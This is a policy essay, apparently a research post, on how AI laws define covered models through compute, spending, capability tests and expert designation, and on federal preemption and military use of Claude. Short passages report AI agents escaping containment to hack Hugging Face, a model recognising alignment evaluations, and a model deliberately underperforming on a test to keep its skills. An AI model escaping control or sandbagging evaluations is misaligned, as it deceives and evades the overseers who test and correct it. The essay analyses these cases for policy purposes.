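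It should also ask how Anthropic counts a model built on an earlier one. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, gives the figure as the compute for a single training run. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later upgrades it with another 4 × 10^25. Neither run crosses the American threshold, but the upgraded model does, because the laws count the compute from both runs.

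If the figure does include everything, the consequences differ from law to law. The table shows them for a hypothetical Claude model whose training took 6 × 10^25 operations in total.

| Text | Is the model covered? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, and largely the New York and Illinois laws | No | Anthropic owes no report when it releases the model, and its safety framework can leave the model out |
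| FRONTIER Act, July version | No | The same, and the yearly audit checks a framework that only has to cover larger models |
| EU AI Act | Yes, as it exceeds 10^25 | Anthropic must notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Executive Order 14409 | Depends on the classified hacking test | Training compute makes no difference |

Anthropic itself probably remains a frontier developer under the American laws, because training a single model with more than 10^26 operations is enough to qualify. One commenter replying to backslashN thought the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were probably above that threshold. If so, the laws would apply to Anthropic but not to most of the models it released this year.

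The EU's lower threshold does better, though it may still miss some models. "Considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 5 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^24, and the second figure would be too low to trigger the EU's presumption.

California's legislators partly foresaw the problem. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. The legislators evidently expected frontier models to stay above the law's threshold.

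### Six times less compute each year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests of ability on a common scale and estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, the compute needed after *t* years to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today is:

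10^26 / 6^t

The table also shows a slower rate, since nobody knows whether the trend will last.

| Years from now | Sixfold gain each year | Threefold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

A model as capable as one just above California's threshold today would fall below the EU's threshold in about 15 months at the sixfold rate, or about 25 months at the threefold rate. Either way, a threshold that never changes will eventually miss models as capable as those lawmakers considered dangerous enough to regulate when they chose it.

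The sixfold figure is an average across benchmarks, and the gain for a particular dangerous skill, such as designing a pathogen, could be larger or smaller. The figure may also be out of date. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Measured improvement in the finished models' abilities has not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

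### Distillation and time to think

A developer can also save compute by training a model on the output of someone else's. In distillation, a large "teacher" model generates answers and a smaller "student" model trains on them. Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the student has 50 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the parameters and tokens gives 3 × 10^24 operations for the student. No American law in the table would cover the student, even if it had gained much of the teacher's ability.

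The AI Act's recitals go a little further by counting the compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a teacher with 500 billion parameters that generates a trillion tokens of the student's training data adds 10^24 operations. The student's total rises to 4 × 10^24, still less than half the EU threshold. Counting the compute used to train the teacher would put the student over every threshold, but it would also put any small model trained on a few thousand ChatGPT answers over them.

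Compute that a model uses after training doesn't count towards any of these thresholds. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to write 100,000. If it uses the extra tokens to work through a problem and check for mistakes, it may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. A customer who runs a thousand copies in parallel also gets more work done with the same model.

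Kaplan's data show that a model's ability is only loosely related to its results in pretraining, the first stage of training. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The tests used different settings, so small gaps mean little. Part of o3's lead also probably comes from computing power used during the test, because o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

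### Models that stay inside the company

The most capable models may be ones no customer has used. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 凤凰网 notes that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

The California Department of Technology directs companies to a state office that collects summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. But the law's compute threshold for a "frontier model" still applies. If the November model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, Anthropic would not have to mention it, however much research the model was doing.

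A law can also miss an event for reasons unrelated to compute. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is probably because losing control of a model is a reportable incident in California only if it results in death or bodily injury, as *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (Baker Botts, 2025) explains. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has no such condition. California could therefore have covered the hack by rewriting its definition of an incident, but not by lowering its compute threshold.

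### Would a lower threshold sweep in start-ups?

David Sacks, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, makes the opposite complaint. He wrote that the bill Anthropic circulated in Congress in October, which set its threshold at 10^25 operations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On 30 November he argued that this threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used for leading models (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

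Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison. Even if the largest models are near 10^27, several that advanced the frontier were below 10^26. This may be why Anthropic chose 10^25 for its draft, since a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded most of the models it released in 2026.

Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about seven million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A run of 10^26 costs about $140 million. These figures cover only the final run, and failed experiments and salaries can cost far more.

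*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Baker Botts cites another projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by early 2030. These figures count models, and one company may release several a year. The forecasts may also be too high, because they start from public estimates of training compute, and McCandlish says people often overestimate the compute used to train Anthropic's models.

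Still, the number of companies above a fixed threshold will almost certainly grow. Whether that is a flaw depends on what makes a model dangerous. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a start-up that trains with 10^25 operations two years from now will have a model as capable as one that would take 3.6 × 10^26 today. If today's model could help someone make a virus, the start-up's could too, and the company's small size would not reduce the danger. So if a model's capabilities are what make it dangerous, the threshold should fall over time.

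Sacks's position is stronger if danger depends on how a model compares with the models everyone else has. A model whose hacking ability is alarming in 2026 might be harmless by 2028 if banks and power companies have used AI to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. That seems plausible for hacking, where defenders can install a fix within days, but less so for pathogens, because vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute.

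A bill introduced in California in December suggests a way to use a low threshold and still leave start-ups alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that its main limits would apply only to a developer that has both trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year. A start-up with a $14 million training run would fall far short of the spending condition. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

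### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests avoid the problems with efficiency and distillation because they measure what a model can do, such as break into a power station, regardless of how it learned to do it. However, nobody can test a model before it exists, so a duty that applies during training, such as protecting the model from theft, needs an earlier trigger.

The tests also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a set of exam-style questions published in 2020, used to be a standard measure of language models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, and the practical maximum is about 93% because some questions contain errors. A law that defined advanced AI as anything scoring above 90% on MMLU would have worked briefly, then stopped distinguishing the best models from good ones.

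An index that combines many tests lasts longer than a single test, since its makers can add harder ones. But the indexes don't share a scale. Anthropic adapted its index from a public one run by the research group Epoch AI and added many private tests. *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the group's work, warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. A model with a reported score of 149 could be above a legal threshold on one index and below it on the other.

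OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss instead. Each laboratory would agree not to train models below a certain loss until it was better at understanding and monitoring them. This would account for gains in efficiency, since a better training method lowers the loss even if the compute stays the same. Kaplan agrees that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be, but points out that it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone might push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so a regulator would have to give them all the same text and keep it secret. Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much of the company's research they do.

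Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Those evaluations test behaviour rather than capability, and suspicion alone doesn't make a model worse at hacking. But a model could avoid restrictions by failing a capability test on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with a document saying that a high score would lead to the removal of its skills. The model scored far lower than usual. This shows that a model can underperform on purpose, but the researchers designed the situation to encourage it, so the result doesn't establish that such behaviour is common.

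A tester can also underestimate a model that isn't deliberately underperforming, by giving it too little time or the wrong tools. A legal test would need to set a testing budget, perhaps at the most a serious attacker could spend. Open Philanthropy argued in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track for the role governments and companies expect them to play. The problems with scales and test recognition suggest this is still true.

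### Counting a company's money

Some duties make more sense for a company than for a model. Protecting staff who report dangers, guarding against theft and controlling how researchers use unreleased models all concern the whole organisation. A test based on a company's spending suits these duties, and auditors already know how to check accounts. SB 27 would use such a test to regulate companies' internal use of models directly. For a set period after last changing a model, a covered company could test the model or sell access to it, but could not use it to automate the company's own AI research.

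The July version of the FRONTIER Act counts affiliated companies' money together, so a developer couldn't avoid coverage by splitting into two companies. But its definition of AI spending has a small flaw, because it includes "security, or evaluation". A laboratory that had spent $950 million on training could cross the $1 billion threshold by spending another $60 million on safety tests. Lawmakers could easily exclude those costs.

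The larger weakness of a spending trigger is that it can miss companies that copy other companies' models. A group that steals a finished model spends almost nothing on development, and one that distils a rival's model might spend a few million dollars. Efficiency gains make this worse. If chip prices stayed constant and efficiency rose sixfold each year, the $140 million run would cost about $4 million in two years. A revenue test has the same problem and also exempts a rich laboratory with no customers, so there is little reason to prefer it.

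### Asking experts to decide

The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the EU's compute threshold. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that worries them, and the provider can ask for a new assessment six months after a designation. Case-by-case designation suits the distilled student model in the earlier example, because any simple numerical threshold that covered it would also cover hundreds of harmless models.

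Designation leaves providers uncertain and relies on experts knowing which models to examine, with much less documentation available for models below the threshold. It also gives officials discretion they could misuse, as critics suspected the Commerce Department of doing when it acted against Anthropic's models in June. Published criteria and a right of appeal reduce that danger, and the EU has both. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also provides for expert panels, but only to advise on licences for the organisations that would assess the largest developers.

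### Compute as a first filter

Compute remains a useful trigger because it is easy to apply and check. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, or a start-up that fine-tunes an existing model for lawyers, can quickly rule itself out. A regulator can check a developer's figure against its chip purchases and cloud bills. The number of operations used to train a model also stays the same even if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

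*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request before SB 53, takes a similar view. It calls compute the most attractive threshold based on cost, but says it works best in combination with other measures.

A low threshold, like the EU's broad definition of an AI system, does little harm if it triggers only light duties. A developer above the 10^25 threshold might only have to register, report its compute and run a standard set of tests, which would take a start-up a few weeks. Heavier duties could then depend on test results or on the company's spending. Sacks's objection is a good argument against yearly audits for every company above 10^25, but a weak argument against registration.

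Some doubt that even a low filter will work for long. backslashN worries about international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because the disclosure suggests that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10^26. If he is right, a threshold of 10^25 leaves a tenfold margin, which would last about 15 months at a sixfold yearly gain.

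### Who may change the number?

LawAI, a legal research group, warned in its comment *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. They therefore need updating, which the American texts make difficult.

In California, only the legislature can change the definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider how early the test can be applied, how simple and verifiable it is, and the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also consider the thresholds in international standards and federal law, and prefer to match a federal definition where that serves the law's purposes.

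None of these five considerations is about whether the models above the threshold are more dangerous than those below it. Under the law, "frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", but according to Kaplan it no longer reliably does. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June, six months before his disclosure. It can still consider the new figures, because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

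Legislators had considered faster ways to change these triggers. California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency redefine the covered models by regulation from 2027. An early version of SB 53 allowed the attorney general to adjust which developers it covered. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the changes that answered opponents' concerns included replacing that power with a yearly report and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. If the operations needed for a given ability fall sixfold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would by then take less than 1.7 × 10^25.

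California may change much more than its numerical threshold. In November the state published recommendations for mandatory standards, emergency shutdowns and a power to cap AI that designs its own successors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes baseline standards for "all AI companies", which, taken literally, would include a two-person company selling an app that identifies garden plants. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. Stronger duties make it more important to get the threshold right, because covering the wrong companies and missing the right ones would both do more harm.

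The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let an under secretary of commerce raise its thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the official would decide whether an increase was warranted. The official would have to aim for thresholds that cover the developers and models that pose catastrophic risk and no others, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper chips let more companies reach 10^26, which may justify raising the threshold. But better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it, and the Act would not allow that.

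The EU has no such restriction. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold through a delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without a full legislative process. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change, normally within three months. Under the Act, the threshold should reflect the state of the art, and the text lists algorithmic improvements as one reason to change it.

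Drafters could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model whose training run was at least a tenth that size. Kumar and Manning forecast that this rule would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but the law would stop covering a model that could help make a pathogen once another training run was more than ten times as large as its own. Companies would also have to disclose the size of their largest runs, which they rarely do now.

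American legislators have legal reasons to be careful about giving an agency the EU's flexibility. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power. In 2022 the court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. In 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An official who stretched the term "foundation model" to cover software that only designs proteins would therefore have a weak case if a company sued.

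Changing a number under an express power is much safer, especially if Congress sets the limits itself. For instance, it could let the under secretary use the criteria already in the bill to move the threshold anywhere between 10^24 and 10^27. The change would still be slow, because the July version requires public notice and comment, and then at least 180 days before a new threshold takes effect. If the same delay applied to a reduction, and efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by more than half during the wait. The under secretary would then have to set the threshold for the models expected on the day it took effect.

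## How does the choice of definition change the regulatory question?

Even a perfect threshold would only identify which models a regulator should examine. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether the police should scan a shopping street and how carefully an officer must check a target. The difference between the two kinds of law is clearest when several organisations use the same model for different purposes.

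### One model, four uses

Suppose a company with $600 million in yearly revenue has used 9.6 × 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model, its largest so far. The model handles text, images and video. A supplier builds it into a system that the police use to match faces in real time. An army uses it to search intelligence and propose targets, which officers approve or reject. A social media platform uses it to rank posts. The company uses it to design and run experiments for its next model, with little human help.

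The table shows what happens when the law defines AI by its applications, assuming that EU law governs the police and the platform and that the laws of war govern the army.

| Use | Who has the duty | When it begins | What they have to show | What an authority can order | What goes unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live face matching | The police | Before the cameras go on | That the search is necessary for a permitted purpose, such as finding an abducted child | A court or independent body can refuse permission | What else the model can do |
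| Target nomination | Commanders | Before each attack | That they did everything feasible to verify the target | A superior can cancel the strike; courts mostly act afterwards | Whether the developer should have sold the model for this |
| Feed ranking | The platform, if it is very large | Four months after the Commission designates it | That it has assessed and reduced systemic risks | The Commission can order changes and impose fines | Whether the model is dangerous outside the feed |
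| Automating AI research | Nobody | Never | Nothing | Nothing | Whether anyone should do this at all |

The duties in the first three rows protect identifiable people: shoppers, families living near a target, and teenagers with an account. They hardly involve the developer, which would not have to tell the police that the same model can find flaws in a power station's software, and the police would have little reason to ask.

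The fourth row is empty because automating AI research has no obvious victim. An engineer uses one model to help improve another, and both stay inside the company. Any harm would come later, from what the next model can do.

Laws about advanced AI base duties mainly on the model and its developer, so they don't need to list separate duties for each use.

| Law | Who has the duty | When it begins | What they have to show | What an authority can order | What goes unasked |
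|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on models with systemic risk | The developer | Within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold | That it has evaluated the model and reduced systemic risks | The Commission can demand fixes or take the model off the market | Who belongs on a watchlist |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer, but only above 10^26 | Once it starts training such a model, with reports due at release | How it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use | Whose faces, which targets, which posts |

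At 9.6 × 10^25 training operations, the company has duties in the EU but none under the American frontier laws. Its revenue is high enough to make it a "large" developer in California, but that doesn't matter unless it passes the compute threshold. Another 5 × 10^24 operations of fine-tuning would take it past that threshold. Suppose it does this extra training, the July bill has become law, and the company has spent more than $1 billion on AI in three years. It would then have a large developer's duties.

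The police might then be able to read a public report on the model's capabilities and intended uses, but nobody would have to measure how many innocent people the model flags. The army's strikes would mostly fall outside the law, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A feed that led thousands of teenagers towards videos about self-harm would also fall outside it, because the definition requires a single incident. The June draft had no such condition, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, so separate injuries might have been counted together.

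The frontier law does more than the application laws only for the company's own research. The developer would have to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, and the Secretary could stop that use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The July bill, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, would also let the Secretary restrict a model for particular people, purposes or channels of access. An order could therefore stop the company's automated research and leave the police system running. Unless it provided otherwise, the order would cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, which partly addresses the distillation problem. But the Secretary could not issue an order merely because the face matching was unfair.

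### What counts as proof

Under a law on AI applications, officials have to decide whether a particular use on particular people is acceptable. If the law covers advanced AI, they have to decide who may build what and how fast. They also have to decide what proof to require from developers, which is harder than it looks.

In the earlier shopping street example, 10 of the 14 alerts were wrong. A judge can look at that number, ask who was on the watchlist, and decide whether the search was worth it. People can agree on how many alerts were wrong even though they will disagree about that decision.

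The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a different test for the very largest developers, which doesn't apply to our company because we are too small. A licensed assessor would judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose one assessor estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the model helps someone release a pathogen that kills 100,000 people, which amounts to ten expected deaths a year. Another assessor estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000, which amounts to a hundred. There is no record of past attacks that could show which estimate is right.

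Another flaw in the test is that large benefits, such as faster drug discovery, could let a model pass with a serious risk that a cheap safeguard would remove. If the police could easily have halved the number of false alerts from their cameras, they would struggle to defend the remaining error rate by arguing that the cameras also help find lost children.

In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues that legislators should be very sure of an AI risk before acting on it. He opposed California's SB 1047 because the models of the time couldn't reflect on their work, catch mistakes and backtrack, but he said publicly that he would reconsider if that changed. OpenAI then released o1, which convinced him that it had, and he came to support SB 53. He is cautious because early rules are hard to undo. He thinks SB 1047's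 compute thresholds were out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. A reader replied that waiting can also lock in a bad path, since AI politics may get uglier and good laws harder to pass.

Ball has a good and rare habit of naming in advance the evidence that would change his mind. This works when the evidence is public, as it was with o1, but much less well for our company's internal research, where the company would see the warning signs first and might be the only one to see them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes to fix this by having developers confidentially tell the federal government every quarter how far they have automated their research. That seems a sensible minimum, because it would give officials information before they had to decide whether to stop anything.

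The government would also need people who can judge the proof. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that one proposed requirement for assessing frontier models would be enforceable only to the extent that CAISI, the federal testing body, had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. A frontier law concentrates the work in one office that has to hire from the same small pool of experts as the companies, while an application law spreads it among courts, police inspectors and consumer agencies that already exist.

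### How the EU's law about uses acquired rules for models

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 regulated AI almost entirely by its use and had no provisions for models without a particular purpose.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the proposal was still under negotiation. EU governments agreed that December that the Act should address general-purpose systems, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on what it called foundation models. CSIS says the EU "scrambled to modify" the Act. France, Germany and Italy objected that autumn, arguing that the law should regulate applications of AI and leave models to codes of conduct. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with stricter rules for the most capable.

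A law purely about uses had a practical problem, because the supplier of a high-risk system has to answer for things such as the quality of its training data. The supplier in our example can't do this, since another company trained the model. The Act therefore makes developers of general-purpose models give technical information to the businesses that build on them. This duty concerns models, but largely so that the rules on uses can work.

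The stricter rules have a different purpose. They require a developer whose model poses systemic risk to evaluate and reduce that risk, even if none of its customers has a high-risk use. The three governments were right that this was a new kind of regulation, but I think they were wrong that it was unnecessary, because no list of uses would have required anyone to test whether a model could help design a pathogen.

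The two parts also have different enforcers. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models, while national authorities supervise most uses. If the police system in our example wrongly flagged hundreds of people, the national authority might blame the model and the AI Office might blame how the supplier set the threshold. Having both kinds of rule makes such disputes possible, but leaving out either kind would be worse.

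### Development for Washington, use for the states

American legislators have used the same distinction to decide which level of government regulates AI. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have preempted, or overridden, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use and deploy them.

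Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a LessWrong post, notes that the draft's override of state law applied to the development of any AI model, while its new federal duties fell on a few large developers. The post calls it a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill because those duties were mostly publishing, reporting and auditing.

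Development and use are hard to separate even for face matching. Under the June draft, a state could have banned the police from scanning crowds, but it might not have been able to make the developer test the model on faces of different races before selling it. That requirement would regulate development, even though it protects the people being scanned.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that its sweeping override would make it do more harm than good as written.

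The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has a narrower clause. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they handle it, and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. The test on faces of different races would survive, and so, probably, would California's training-data summaries, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. States would lose less authority than under the June override, which would have expired after three years. But the July clause has no end date, so they would not regain that authority unless Congress changed the law.

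The distinction between use and development fails for our company's fourth use, because automating AI research both uses one model and develops the next. Under the June draft, a state limit on it would probably have counted as regulating development. Oddly, the July clause, read literally, prevents a state from requiring a company to disclose the catastrophic risks of its automated research, but does not clearly prevent the state from banning the research. A company that sued over a ban would cite another passage, which protects state rules on use only if they put no duties on developers over training or release, and a court could rule for either side.

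The sponsors' main argument is that companies need one standard. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes a co-sponsor who wants uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". For now, state laws differ mostly on present-day applications. The three states' frontier laws are much alike, whereas California, Florida and Arkansas have quite different triggers for regulating social media feeds, and the bill would leave those triggers in place. A better argument for federal rules on development is that a company can't sensibly train one frontier model for California and another for Texas, whereas a platform can show Californians a different feed.

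Several later proposals drop the override of state AI laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has none, and Rep. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" when her office announced it in November. But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined a power to block models with such an override, and Anthropic's October draft would also have displaced some state AI laws.

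Overriding state law is easier to justify when the federal law is strong. Under the June draft, states would have given up their power to control development in return for federal rules that mostly produced information. If Congress wants a single standard for development, an expiry date like the one in that draft would at least force it to check later whether the arrangement had worked.

### A contract in place of a law

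In the dispute over Claude, Anthropic's contract terms determined what the American military could do with a general-purpose model until the government rejected them. Neither kind of law settled the question.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

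In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models aren't reliable enough, and he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

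These terms were in effect application rules. Like a statute on facial recognition, they identified a use and, in the case of surveillance, the people it affected. They also had the same kind of gaps. The surveillance term protected only Americans. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop "entirely", so the army in our example could have kept using the model to propose targets as long as an officer approved each one.

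The terms were a weak substitute for law. The court found that they were purely contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the military used its model. They also bound only Anthropic's customers, so a customer could escape the ban on mass surveillance by changing supplier. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

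Amodei told the department that Anthropic's restrictions came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, which a legislature would struggle to match. That knowledge supports the restriction on weapons better than the one on surveillance, because a developer is well placed to judge whether its model is reliable but has no special authority on how much a government should know about its citizens.

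Anthropic refused the new clause on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The department relied on two statutes that define that term differently, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | The narrower statute | The 2018 procurement security law |
|---|---|---|
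| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The California judge also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court disagreed about the motive in the case before it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), much depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that a company can manipulate its product with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the word required deception because it appeared in a list with "sabotage".

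The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in the appeals case, argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". It has a point about accountability, since nobody elected Anthropic. But "lawful" is a meaningful limit only if legislators have addressed the question, and they mostly haven't for purchased data. A statute on domestic surveillance would address both AFPI's objection and Anthropic's concern, and would apply to every vendor.

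Such a statute matters more after September. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the government's terms or risk the same designation. If her reading of the majority is right, developers will be much less willing to put limits on use in their contracts. The July version of the FRONTIER Act wouldn't replace those limits, because it excludes lawful federal activity.

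### How fast may AI improve?

The proposed SAFE AI Act would let CAISI hold developers of advanced AI to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". By contrast, proposed laws on facial recognition don't limit how much the technology may improve in a year, and greater accuracy usually counts in its favour.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development.

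The main argument for a limit is that it would give institutions time. The FRONTIER Act would require an official to review its thresholds at least every two years. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold between reviews two years apart.

Suppose CAISI allowed time horizons to double only once a year. The best public models, now at 27 hours, could reach 54 hours in a year instead of about 270. CAISI would then have to decide whose progress to measure. If each company had to stay within twice its own previous best, a company at 7 hours could reach only 14, and the rule would protect the leaders' advantage. A common ceiling of 54 hours would let the others catch up. It also fits the purpose better, because the danger comes from the most capable models, whoever builds them. Either limit would have to cover unreleased models as well as public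 ones.

A limit on the pace of AI development also slows beneficial uses along with harmful ones, whereas a government can restrict face matching and leave medical diagnosis alone. The loss depends on what the extra progress would have brought, which nobody can measure beforehand. Senator Sanders would accept a much larger loss. His bill would halt advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The length of that pause would depend on how quickly officials wrote the rules, while a limit on pace would let some progress continue.

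Foreign developers also complicate an American limit, which would slow American companies first. Whether that made anyone safer would depend on how far behind the foreign developers were and whether their governments adopted limits too. This is presumably why the employees asked for an international effort.

Regulators could instead restrict the activity that might produce the speed, which is our company's fourth use. CAISI could require people to choose the experiments and approve the results. An inspector could check that more easily than growth in capability, which is hard to measure. But the rule would have the same weakness as human approval in targeting, because an engineer could also approve a result after looking at it for only five seconds.

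## Should policy still be divided into near-term and long-term?

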